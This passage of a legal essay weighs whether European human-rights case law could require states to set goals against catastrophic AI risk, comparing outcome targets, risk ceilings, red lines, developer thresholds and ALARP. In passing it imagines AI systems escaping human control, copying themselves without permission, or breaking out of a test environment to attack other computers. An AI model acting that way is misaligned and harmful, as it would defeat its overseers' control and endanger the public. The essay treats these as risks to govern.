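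The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is more specific. It requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction either. Its articles do not, but its preamble mentions problems in keeping models under control, and the accompanying code of practice names loss of control as a risk that companies must assess. The Act binds all 27 EU members but not the other 19 parties to the Convention, which include the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey.

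On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought together about 50 heads of state and government, company leaders and researchers, in Paris and online. In the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée, policy-makers, researchers and developers committed themselves to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that the French communiqué set no timetable or sanctions. Two weeks later, participants in an AI safety summit in Barbados urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

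The outcome goal therefore does fairly well on acceptance. Governments with very different views on regulation have repeatedly named the same two dangers, and mass death is plainly a harm to people. The goal does less well on evidence, because experts disagree about how likely these outcomes are, and they disagree more sharply about loss of control than about misuse.

Preventing loss of control does not work as a national target. No government has said how much protection it will achieve by 2030, or how anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. Taken literally, "prevent" means reducing the risk to zero, and a state could be sure of doing that only by stopping the technology. The Court would be unlikely to demand this, because it has held since *Osman* in 1998 that positive obligations must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. A state that accepts some risk has to decide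 how much, and none of the statements gives an amount.

Compliance is also difficult to check, because a country that has had no AI catastrophe may have protected its people well or just been lucky. The rubbish tip in Ümraniye operated for about twenty years before it exploded, and for most of that time someone judging by deaths alone could have concluded that Istanbul was managing it safely.

### A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe

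A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe would supply the missing amount. It is the purest form of an acceptable-risk level, a stated limit on how likely or severe a harm may be before someone must stop the activity or make it safer.

In their Seoul statement, ministers said they planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release issued the same day, announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The statement itself is weaker, since the ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit. Only nine of the 27 signatory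 countries were parties to the Convention. China took part in the talks but is not listed as a signatory.

Neither the final declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025 nor that of the Delhi summit in February 2026 set any such thresholds. The Paris declaration focused on inclusive and sustainable AI, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it. The Delhi declaration dealt mainly with wider access to AI and its economic benefits. When the supporters of the November 2026 Paris Call listed the earlier efforts it built on, they mentioned the safety commitments that companies had made in Seoul but not the promise that ministers had made there.

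The United Nations might eventually fill the gap. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres says the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, which is roughly what the IPCC did for climate policy, and a court could come to rely on its reports as courts have relied on the IPCC's. However, the General Assembly asked the panel to inform policy without prescribing it, so it cannot choose an acceptable-risk level for governments, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. In Barbados Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), they could start by agreeing safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, but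 the list did not include a numerical ceiling on risk.

Regulators use such ceilings elsewhere. The best-known British example is in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, first published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety. It divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. For members of the public endangered by an activity that benefits society as a whole, the unacceptable region begins at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. HSE would in principle rule out an activity above that limit whatever its benefits, unless it could be made safer or there were exceptional reasons to keep it.

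If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's yearly chance of dying in it equals the yearly chance that it happens. The limit of 1 death per 10,000 people a year therefore caps that chance at 0.01%.

If the chance of such a catastrophe is 5% over the next century, spread evenly, it is about 0.05% a year. That is five times the limit, so the activity is unacceptable. If the chance over the century is 0.01%, it is 0.0001% a year, or one in a million, which is a hundredth of the limit. One in a million is also HSE's boundary for the broadly acceptable region, below which it would not usually ask for anything more. Whether the technology meets the limit therefore depends on which estimate is used, and the two differ by a factor of 500.

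We cannot determine by measurement which estimate is right. HSE could compare its limits with accident records. It calculated, for example, that gas had killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain in the late 1990s. No such record exists for an event that has never happened and could happen only once. The carbon budget in the Swiss case also depended on a probability, but it was calculated using methods that climate scientists broadly share. With AI, an official who wanted a particular verdict could probably find a respectable expert whose estimate supported it.

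HSE is cautious about these limits, calling them guidelines that "rarely bite" because public concern usually decides the matter before the individual risk gets so high. It has a separate criterion for accidents with many victims: a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of killing 50 or more people at one major industrial site is intolerable. But it warns that this figure may not be valid for very different kinds of risk. It also thinks that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". For extinction, that view may be more relevant than the 1 in 10,000 limit, and it suggests banning particular dangers outright.

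A state could already legislate a ceiling with a deadline, so it works reasonably well as a national target. But no known agreement between states sets such a ceiling for AI, so it fails on acceptance. It also fails on compliance, because nobody could show convincingly whether a country was above or below it.

### Red lines

A red line is a ban on a particular behavior or use of an AI system. It avoids arguments about probability by specifying what must not happen. For example, a government might forbid anyone to release a model that can design a biological weapon or copy itself to other computers without permission.

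The idea has many supporters outside government. The *Global call for AI red lines*, an open letter launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement and an independent organisation to carry it out. More than 200 politicians and scientists, including ten Nobel laureates, signed it at launch. The signatories gave examples, such as autonomous weapons, self-replicating systems and the use of AI in nuclear warfare, but did not ask for any specific line. That probably made signatures easier to collect, and it left governments with the hard task of choosing the lines. By late November 2026, they had announced no such agreement.

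European law already contains some red lines. The AI Act prohibits several practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated matters. These bans apply from a fixed date and regulators can fine violators, so a red line can satisfy the tests on acceptance, dates and compliance. But the bans mostly protect people from discrimination, manipulation and surveillance, and none of them forbids a model with a catastrophic capability.

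The talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it is for states to agree on even one limit. Before a week of talks in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control. The conference ended with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Most countries supported work towards a treaty, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome. The comparison is imperfect because these weapons raise military questions that a ban on releasing a dangerous commercial model would not. Still, governments had been discussing the weapons for well over a decade, and three Convention states backed the proposal.

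The United States and China could do the most to make a line on frontier models effective, since their companies build the leading ones, but they have agreed on much less. At their summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi apparently agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, alongside a wider dialogue on the technology. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither country's companies currently supply the information such a channel would need. No federal law in the United States specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not require them to report to regulators either. An incident channel is also designed for cases where something has already gone wrong, and it sets no limit on what a model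 may do.

Whether anyone can check compliance with a red line depends on what the line forbids. Investigators can often establish after the fact that someone used a model for a prohibited purpose. A ban on a capability is harder to enforce. Testers can prove that a model has a capability by eliciting it, but if they fail, a more skilled user may still find it later. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Their argument is more convincing for duties about process, such as running certain tests before release, than for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

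Red lines also raise a legal difficulty, because a government could argue that a red line is one of the means of preventing mass death, so the state should have a wide margin in deciding whether to adopt it. Lawyers have the same argument about carbon budgets. A claimant would answer that a line such as "no model may give meaningful help with a biological weapon" describes the protection people will have, whereas the tests, licences and fines that enforce it are the means. That answer is reasonable for a line defined by a harm, but weaker for one defined by a technical property such as self-replication, which matters mainly because of what might follow from it.

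### Thresholds written by developers

Companies, not governments, have written the limits for frontier AI. In Seoul, 16 technology companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. According to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, each company had to set out when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and how it would keep them below that threshold. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the threshold.

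Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that companies would set the risk thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and that countries would collaborate on thresholds "where risks become severe". Companies have produced documents in which they typically define a capability, such as being able to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Few developers state a probability of catastrophe that they would accept.

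The European Union has built this practice into its law. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter must define its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, explain them, and measure its models against them. It must cover four risks in particular: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the risk is not acceptable under those criteria, the company must take further measures before going ahead. It must also send its framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

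This is the nearest thing in European law to an acceptable-risk level for catastrophic AI risk, but the company chooses the level, and the states have accepted only a procedure. The equivalent in the climate case would have been a Swiss law telling every cement works and airline to choose an emissions limit and justify it to an official. Such a law might have reduced emissions, but the Court would hardly have regarded it as a national target. Two companies can also choose different levels, so people's protection depends on whose model an attacker uses.

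A government might reply that this is unavoidable for now, because developers know far more about their models than officials do, and that the AI Office can challenge criteria that are too lax. If the Office did so consistently, its decisions might gradually produce a public standard. Until then, an outsider can check only whether a company has followed its own rules, which the company can usually change.

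Developers' thresholds may be more useful to claimants as evidence than as a goal, because the *Osman* test depends on what the authorities knew or ought to have known. If a company announced that its model had crossed the company's own danger threshold, then released the model without the promised safeguards, a government could not easily claim that it had no warning. The 1991 expert report had a similar effect in *Öneryıldız*.

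### Risk reduced as far as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". Safety engineers call this ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". A state could adopt this goal for frontier AI without listing forbidden capabilities or agreeing on a probability.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which the regulator has since withdrawn, explains how its inspectors applied the idea to chemical plants and other sites where a major accident could happen. The operator first had to follow recognised good practice. It then had to say what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it had not done so. If a further measure looked reasonable on engineering grounds, the operator had to adopt it unless the cost was "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Where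 the risk was high, an operator might have to spend several times the value of the benefit, and the guidance mentions a suggested maximum of ten times.

This approach suits a technology that changes quickly, since the duty becomes stricter whenever someone invents a better or cheaper safeguard. It also puts the burden of explanation on the company, which has the information. A judge would find it familiar, because the Court asked much the same thing as HSE's second question when it noted in *Öneryıldız* that a gas-extraction system had been available at a reasonable cost.

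As a protective goal, however, it has two weaknesses. The first is that it depends on good practice, which inspectors can use as a minimum standard even when nobody can calculate the risk. Chemical engineers have had generations to develop such a standard, but frontier AI developers still disagree on how to test for dangerous capabilities, and the common framework that the Paris Call promises does not yet exist. Without a recognised minimum, an inspector would have to start by weighing costs against benefits, and the benefit of a safeguard depends on the same disputed probability that makes a numerical ceiling unworkable.

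The other, more serious weakness is that the test of reasonable practicability does not itself set an upper limit on risk. In HSE's scheme, the test decides how far an operator must reduce a risk that is already in the tolerable region. An operator whose risk is above that region must reduce it almost regardless of cost. If a state adopted the test for AI without the upper limit, a developer could do everything reasonably practicable, still face a considerable chance of catastrophe, and lawfully carry on.

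A state that adopted this goal would also have no target to reach by a set date. It would be promising to make developers take reasonable precautions, which is close to what the Court already expects of states under its ordinary due diligence standard. A government might like that, because judges would have no separate aim to review and almost everything would become a question of means, where states have a wide margin of appreciation.

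### The closest candidate

Preventing loss of control and mass-casualty misuse is the strongest candidate for the protective goal. Governments have repeatedly recognised these dangers, and ministers from nine Convention states acknowledged in Seoul that preventing misuse and misalignment was necessary. Red lines are also a serious candidate, because a state could more easily turn them into legal duties with deadlines. But governments have so far declined to agree on any red lines for catastrophic AI risk, so a court that relied on them would be imposing limits to which states had not consented.

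The outcome goal fails the third test because it has only the equivalent of the climate goal's upper layer. Switzerland's case would have had the same gap if states had promised to avoid dangerous warming but never mentioned carbon neutrality. The outcome goal also fails the fourth test, since nobody can monitor progress towards a target that hasn't been set. A national parliament could fix this without waiting for other countries. It could adopt a few red lines, or approve the thresholds that developers now choose for themselves, and set dates for them. Judges could then hold the state to its own law.

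A claimant could complain simply that a state has no national target. Switzerland broke the Convention partly because it had no target for 2025 to 2030, and the Court did not need to decide the correct figure. A lawyer could argue that a government which acknowledged the danger in Seoul, and said it planned to identify thresholds, has had long enough to put some level of protection into law. The government would respond that Switzerland had joined a treaty built around national targets, while the ministers in Seoul expressed only an "ambition" to develop proposals.

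## Step two: decide how much freedom the state has in setting that goal

Switzerland had joined a treaty built around national targets, and no government has joined one for AI. How much that difference matters depends on why the European Court of Human Rights gave states less freedom over their climate goals. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the court gave two reasons, the gravity of the threat and a general consensus, after listing a set of facts about climate change in paragraph 542. A lawyer can check whether each of those facts also holds for frontier AI.

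### The Court's reasons, applied to AI

No known judgment applies these reasons to AI, so the last column is a matter of argument.

| Reason | Climate change in KlimaSeniorinnen | Frontier AI | Support for a reduced margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Deaths in heatwaves now, a possible threat to humanity later | Possible mass death or extinction | Strong, if the risk is real |
| Irreversibility | A grave risk of passing the point of no return | People might never regain control of an escaped system | Strong, if the risk is real |
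| Urgency | An IPCC finding that time to act was running out | Forecasts, but no agreed deadline | Moderate |
| Scientific evidence | IPCC findings that no government in the case disputed | No consensus on whether AI threatens human existence | Weak |
| Link to human rights | Scientists, governments and courts recognised it | Governments recognise it in general terms | Moderate |
| Effects across borders | Emissions do harm far from their source | A model built in one country can do harm in another | Strong |
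| States' poor record | Several decades of inadequate action | A few years of slow action | Weak |
| Consensus and commitments | Treaties, and commitments to carbon neutrality | Mostly political statements, with no agreed level of protection | Weak |

Severity and irreversibility help a claimant most. Heatwaves already kill people, and the Court acknowledged in paragraph 421 that climate change may threaten humanity's existence in the longer term. An AI catastrophe could be at least as deadly and irreversible. The Court also noted in paragraph 420 that future generations will bear the consequences of present failures but have no say in present decisions. It thought this made short-term interests more likely to prevail and gave judges an additional reason to review what governments do. Extinction would be the extreme case of this, although the Court said that states owe their legal obligations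 under the Convention to people alive now.

In paragraph 421, the Court also said that even if climate change poses existential risks in the long term, fighting it involves short-term conflicts of interest, which democratic institutions must weigh under the supervision of the courts. Claimants therefore cannot take the decision away from parliament just by showing a danger to the whole species.

A claimant who cannot establish how likely an AI catastrophe is might rely instead on how many people it could kill. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Druzin and colleagues cite, similarly argues that even a small probability of existential catastrophe could matter a great deal in practice. A court is unlikely to accept this argument on its own, because the same argument could be made for any extinction scenario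 anyone could describe. In paragraph 438, the Court required evidence that a risk meets a certain threshold before a state has any positive obligation.

Urgency is harder to establish for AI than for climate change. Every tonne of carbon dioxide uses up part of a limited budget, so scientists can calculate the harm from delay. Nobody can do that for AI, because the timing depends on when developers will build systems with dangerous capabilities. Druzin and colleagues quote a legislative analysis of a Californian bill on frontier models (vetoed in September 2024) that referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A claimant would reply that parliaments can take years to pass a law, so a government that waits for the dangerous model to appear will act too late. That is a good argument for starting now, but a judge couldn't use it to set a deadline for finishing.

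The link to human rights is easier to establish for catastrophic AI risk than it was for climate change. Courts have not yet recognised this link for AI, whereas they had for climate change, but they would need little expert evidence to see how mass death affects the right to life. The causal chain in the climate case, from a car's exhaust to a death in a heatwave, was much longer.

Cross-border effects help a claimant to show that the threat is grave, but they also give the government a defence. A European government could argue that it can make little difference because the leading models come from California and China. Switzerland made a similar argument about its small share of world emissions. The Court replied in paragraph 444 that a state is responsible if it failed to take reasonable measures that "could have had a real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. That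 test comes from the Court's general case law on positive obligations, so a claimant could use it in an AI case. The Court's other reply, that each state has its own share of responsibility, would be less useful. It drew on the UN climate convention, in which states had accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", and no known treaty divides responsibility for AI in that way.

States' poor record so far adds little to the case for limiting their freedom to set the goal. Druzin and colleagues criticize governments for acting slowly on catastrophic risk, and they mention President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration revoked. But the Convention does not bind the United States, and the European Union passed its AI Act within a year of the Bletchley summit, so a court could not yet describe states' record as decades of neglect.

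### How far experts disagree about the danger

In KlimaSeniorinnen, neither Switzerland nor the intervening governments disputed the IPCC's findings or denied that there was a climate emergency. The Court could therefore accept as fact (paragraph 436) that humans are changing the climate, that this seriously threatens human rights, that states know about the threat and can act effectively against it, that the risks are lower if warming stays within 1.5°C, and that current efforts will not meet that limit. For AI, a claimant could easily prove that states know of the alleged danger, since they have signed statements about it. The government could contest almost everything else, and nobody has identified a limit for AI that corresponds to 1.5°C.

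Seghers (2024) argues in *Scientific complexity and judicial legitimacy* that the strength of the climate science justified the reduced margin. He thinks the Court showed restraint because it only translated a scientific and social consensus into legal terms. A judge who narrowed the margin for AI could not rely on that defence, because there is no comparable consensus on AI.

Even advocates of regulation do not claim such a consensus exists. Druzin and colleagues claim general agreement only that the risk is above zero. A government could accept that and concede almost nothing, because the risk of an asteroid strike is also above zero.

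The survey evidence is striking but limited. Druzin and colleagues report that the researchers who feared a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war in the 2022 survey put the chance of AI ending the human species at 10% or higher, but most respondents did not express that fear. The survey is also more than four years old and covered only researchers in natural language processing, one branch of AI. Most importantly, it collected opinions, whereas the IPCC assesses a large body of research based on measurements. A court that treated the two as equivalent would be easy to criticize.

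Statements by officials may be more useful to a claimant. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden, then the British deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres spoke of an "existential threat" at Davos four months later. A government whose ministers have made such statements would find it hard to argue before the European Court of Human Rights that the danger is imaginary. It could still argue that the minister was expressing concern about a possibility that its scientists have since found to be remote.

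Evidence from developers would be more concrete. A company's own tests might suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or a system might break out of its test environment and attack other computers. Such evidence can show that a dangerous capability exists or that a safeguard has failed. It does not show how likely a catastrophe is, and a sceptic could fairly say that extinction scenarios assume systems much more capable than these. A well-advised claimant would therefore probably begin with misuse. Biological weapons already exist and people know what they do, whereas a claim about loss of control requires the court to accept a longer chain of predictions.

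The claimant might also have trouble obtaining the test results. The Court normally requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but it said in paragraph 427 that it applies this standard flexibly where evidence is hard to get, for instance because only the government has it. In an AI case the company often has the evidence instead, so the claimant would have to argue that the government should have made the company hand it over.

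A recognised scientific body could narrow the state's freedom to set this goal. The Court explained in paragraph 429 that it trusts the IPCC because the IPCC is an intergovernmental body of independent experts with a rigorous method for choosing literature, procedures for reviewing and approving its reports, and a way to investigate and correct mistakes. The UN's new scientific panel on AI would need comparable safeguards to earn the same trust. Until it earns that trust, a court could probably conclude from the evidence that a state must take catastrophic AI risk seriously, but not that it must keep the risk below any particular level.

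### Three readings of paragraph 543

The argument for a reduced margin for frontier AI is therefore fairly strong on the first ground, provided the risk is real, and weak on the second. The Court did not explain how the two grounds relate to each other, and lawyers could read paragraph 543 in three ways.

**Both grounds are needed.** This is the most natural reading of the sentence, in which the gravity of the threat "and" the general consensus together call for a reduced margin. If it is right, states keep a wide margin in setting goals for AI until they agree on what they are trying to achieve, however serious the danger. The objection is that this rewards inaction, because states could stay free to neglect a danger by refusing to agree on a goal.

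**Gravity is enough.** On this view, the consensus was only evidence of how grave the threat was, since governments would hardly have promised to transform their economies for a minor problem. The Court's reference to a consensus about "the stakes involved" offers some support for this reading. A claimant who proved that AI could cause mass death could then ask for strict review without pointing to any international commitment. However, the judges would have no agreed goal to apply, so they would have to choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. Judge Eicke's doubts about the Court's technical competence would then be much harder to answer than they were in the climate case.

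**On one reading, consensus alone reduces states' freedom.** The gravity of climate change only explains why states made the commitments that reduce it. Paragraph 456 supports this reading, because the Court said there that the consensus came in particular from international mechanisms that states had joined voluntarily and from the commitments they had undertaken to respect. But if agreement were all that mattered, the Court would not have needed to mention the nature and gravity of the threat, and states would have less freedom even on trivial matters on which they happened to agree.

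The first and third readings currently lead to the same result for AI because states have not agreed on a goal. The case therefore depends on whether gravity can be enough without consensus. The Court's judgments on embryos and toxic waste help answer this question, though none of them concerned how to set a national target.

### When states disagree

In *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007), Natallie Evans wanted to use stored embryos, but British law let her former fiancé veto this. The Grand Chamber found no violation of her rights. Family Law's *The Evans Case* (2007) reports that the court relied on the lack of a European consensus, the clarity of the British rules and the balance they struck between the two people's interests.

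In *S.H. and Others v. Austria* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights restated the *Evans* principle that the margin is wider where states have reached no consensus on how much an interest matters or how best to protect it, particularly if the case raises sensitive moral or ethical issues. The applicants were two couples who needed in vitro fertilisation (IVF) with donated eggs or sperm, which Austrian law prohibited.

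By the time of the judgment, only Austria and three other states still banned sperm donation, and eight banned egg donation. The Court saw a "clear trend" towards allowing both and an emerging European consensus. It still gave Austria a wide margin, because the trend did not yet rest on "settled and long-standing principles" and the field was changing quickly. Austria won by thirteen votes to four. A few summit declarations about AI are unlikely to narrow the margin decisively, given that a trend in national legislation across Europe did not.

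*S.H.* also makes a claimant's case harder because the Court said that the margin covers both a state's decision to intervene in the area and the detailed rules it then adopts. A government would argue that it is equally free to decide whether to regulate frontier AI at all.

The claimant could answer that nobody's life was at stake in *S.H.*, and that the disagreement was mainly about values. Europeans may keep disagreeing about egg donation however much research is done, and an international judge has no special insight into who is right. States agree that mass death is bad but disagree about how likely it is and what to do about it, and research can narrow the disagreement about likelihood. However, under *Evans*, the margin is also wider when states agree on the interest but not on how to protect it, which describes AI quite well.

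*S.H.* also does not show that uncertainty entitles a state to do nothing. The Court observed that the consequences of laws on artificial procreation might become clear only after a long time, and found it understandable that states acted "with particular caution". Austria had used its freedom to restrict a new technology. The same reasoning would help a government that imposed strict limits on AI and faced a complaint from a developer. It is less clear that it would help a government that imposed no limits, although the Court said that broadly similar principles apply whether a state has interfered with a right or failed to protect it.

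Although Austria won, the Court criticised its parliament for never having thoroughly reassessed the law in the light of scientific and social change. Austria's own constitutional court had warned in 1999 that the law reflected the science of its day. The Strasbourg judges said that states need to keep such a fast-moving area under review. Judge de Gaetano, who voted with the majority, thought it "neither here nor there" whether parliament had reassessed the law. Still, this is the closest the Court has come to telling a state with a wide margin that it must keep examining a new technology.

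The four dissenting judges complained that the majority had assessed the law as it stood in 1999, although the judgment was delivered in 2011. An AI case decided on that basis would concern models that nobody used any more. KlimaSeniorinnen is a better precedent here because the Court assessed Swiss law as it stood when it adopted the judgment.

### When the science is uncertain

*Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the case about industrial risks, is an important authority for the view that scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state from acting. The European Court of Human Rights relied on it in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) and applied the idea to the right to life.

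For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals illegally dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in an area of 90 municipalities around Naples and Caserta, known as the *Terra dei Fuochi* or Land of Fires. Italy argued that no scientific proof linked the pollution to any particular applicant's illness. The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 2 (*A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life*, Verfassungsblog, 2025). Heri (2025) describes the Court's approach to causality as risk-based.

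The Court accepted that the residents faced a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, and that the risk was imminent because they had long lived amid ongoing pollution. They did not have to prove that a specific substance had caused a specific disease.

Paragraph 391 of the judgment is the most important for AI. Citing *Tătar*, the Court said that uncertainty about the precise effects on an applicant's health could not remove the duty to protect, since one of the most important parts of that duty is to investigate the risk and assess how serious it is. Otherwise a state could fail to investigate and then use its ignorance to deny that it had any duty. If a government defended its inaction on AI by pointing out that nobody knows how dangerous the technology is, a claimant could make the same argument and ask what the government has done to find out.

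The comparison has limits. The pollutants included known carcinogens such as dioxins. Italy did not deny that exposure to them was dangerous, and the Court stressed that the Italian authorities had known about the general risk for a long time. The uncertainty was about how the pollution had affected particular people. With AI, people disagree about whether the general danger exists, at least for loss of control.

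The part of the judgment on early scientific evidence is closer to the AI problem. Studies published in 2004 and 2005 found rising rates of cancer in the affected areas but did not establish a definite link with the waste. The Court thought they still raised "credible prima facie concerns" that called for more research as a matter of priority. The Court was struck that Italy took no systematic approach to identifying the polluted areas until 2013, although the authorities had known of the main aspects of the problem for almost two decades. A claimant could argue from this that credible warnings oblige a state to investigate, even if they do not oblige it to adopt any particular safeguard.

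In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court said that Italy had wide latitude in choosing practical measures, and asked whether it had acted with the diligence that such a serious threat required. The Court did not set a safe level of contamination, or narrow Italy's freedom in the way that *KlimaSeniorinnen* narrowed Switzerland's. Even where lives were at risk, the gravity of the threat created a duty to investigate and respond promptly but did not reduce the state's margin in deciding how safe people had to be.

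These judgments are consistent with *Evans* and *S.H.* *Tătar* and *Cannavacciuolo* concern whether the state has a duty, and uncertainty is a weak reason to deny one, whereas *Evans* and *S.H.* concern how much choice the state has, which increases when states disagree. Together, the four judgments make it unlikely that gravity alone would narrow a state's margin in setting the level of an AI goal, but they leave open whether gravity could require the state to have some goal.

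### Was the reduced margin made for climate change alone?

A government could object that the reduced margin does not apply to AI because the Court designed it only for climate change. The Court said in paragraph 422 that it would be wrong to transfer its older environmental case law directly to climate change, and that it would develop a "tailored" approach. It repeated in paragraph 540 that it had to adapt its usual rules to a special phenomenon. The government could argue that, by the same reasoning, a lawyer should not simply apply the climate rules to AI.

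The facts strengthen this objection. Greenhouse gases come from farming, heating, transport and most other basic activities of a society, and the Court observed that nobody could label all of these as dangerous. Frontier models come from a few companies. In that respect, AI looks more like the rubbish tip in *Öneryıldız* than like the climate, and in the older cases on dangerous activities the Court gave states a single wide margin. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court also refused to let associations rely on the climate rule on standing from *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

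The claimant's best reply is to ask the Court to apply its method from KlimaSeniorinnen to AI, without assuming the same result. In that case, the Court started from the old principle that regulation must suit the particular activity and its level of risk. It then examined the features of climate change and worked out what followed from them. The reasons it gave in paragraph 542, such as severity, irreversibility and harm across borders, are not unique to greenhouse gases. The large number of sources of emissions made it harder to connect a state's conduct with a particular person's harm, but that is a problem of causation and standing. Having fewer companies to regulate does not seem to be a reason to give a state more freedom in setting its goal.

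Stoyanova's criticism of the judgment unintentionally gives this reply some support. She finds it clear how the special features of climate change altered the rules on who may complain, but not how they shaped the content of the state's duties. If she is right, the absence of some of those features from AI is a weaker reason for refusing to extend the duties. She also thinks the new approach to standing could have implications for other systemic harms with complex causes, although the Court's refusal in *Cannavacciuolo* suggests that it will be slow to extend that approach.

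*Cannavacciuolo* also shows that the Court applies some of *KlimaSeniorinnen* outside climate cases, because it cited that judgment when it said that Italy's authorities had to act in good time. This is only modest evidence, since the Court had taken the principle in *KlimaSeniorinnen* from an earlier Romanian case that was not about climate change.

The reply shows that KlimaSeniorinnen can be relevant to AI, but not that states have a reduced margin in regulating AI. A court using the same method would still consider whether there is consensus, and would find that states have not agreed on any goal as definite as carbon neutrality.

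### A duty to have a goal, but not a particular one

The Court could take a position between the reduced and the wide margin. It could give a state little freedom over whether to set a protective goal for frontier AI and explain its reasons, but much freedom over the level of protection. No known judgment divides the margin in this way, and paragraph 543 refers to "the setting of the requisite aims and objectives" as a single matter.

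The division makes sense if the two grounds in paragraph 543 support different duties. The gravity of a threat is a good reason to require a government to address it, but it does not determine how much protection is enough. In the climate case, the Court could use the states' commitments to carbon neutrality to decide that, so it could require each state to have a target and also say roughly what the target had to be. Without such a consensus, a court could still require a state to have a target without saying what it must be.

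Several existing rules support the same conclusion. In paragraph 539 of *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court repeated that governments must carry out appropriate studies before deciding complex questions, but need not wait for complete data on every point. *Cannavacciuolo* adds a duty to investigate a credible danger to life. In *S.H.*, the Court said that even under a wide margin it would carefully examine the arguments the legislature had considered, and that the area needed continuing review. The Court also found against Switzerland partly because it had no target for some years, not because the judges thought a target too low.

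A state with a duty to have a goal would have to say which harms it means to prevent and define a limit clearly enough that someone could later tell whether it had kept to it. A statement that it takes AI safety seriously would not be enough. It would also have to publish the evidence it relied on, including evidence against its position, and set a date for reviewing the goal. It could still conclude that the sceptics are right. For example, a government might commission a serious assessment, set a strict limit on models that help people make biological weapons, and decline to set one for loss of control because it found the danger too speculative. If it published its reasoning and promised to review the decision after a year, a court would probably accept this. A government that had acknowledged both dangers at a summit and then done nothing would be in a much weaker position.

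The government could object that *S.H.* leaves it free to decide whether to intervene at all. This is a serious objection, and to answer it the claimant must persuade the Court that a threat to life differs from a dispute over medical ethics. *Cannavacciuolo* makes this easier, because in that case the Court inferred a duty to act from the danger itself, without asking whether European states agreed.

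The Court has never told a state to publish an acceptable-risk level for rubbish tips, so a government might also ask why AI should need an explicit goal. Judges can measure other dangerous industries against established good practice, but frontier AI has none, so judges would need an explicit goal instead.

Critics of weak regulation would object instead that a state could satisfy the duty with a goal that protects nobody. For example, parliament could set the goal that no AI system will kill more than a million people in a year. The duty to give reasons would make this somewhat harder, since ministers would have to defend the figure in public and explain why they had departed from their own experts' advice. A wide margin also has limits, as the ruling against Turkey shows. But a state with competent lawyers could probably still write a lax goal that survived review. Stoyanova's criticism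 that the climate duties remain abstract would apply even more strongly to a duty on AI.

The division is still better than the alternatives. If the gravity of the risk were enough to reduce the whole margin, judges would have to choose an acceptable level of AI risk without agreed science or an agreed standard. If states had a wide margin over everything, a government could treat the lack of agreement as a reason never to form a view. A duty to set a goal and justify it would leave the level to elected politicians but make them state it openly. Once a government had put a limit into law, judges could also enforce it if the government missed it, as Switzerland missed its 2020 target.

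## Step three: weigh the contested benefits of AI

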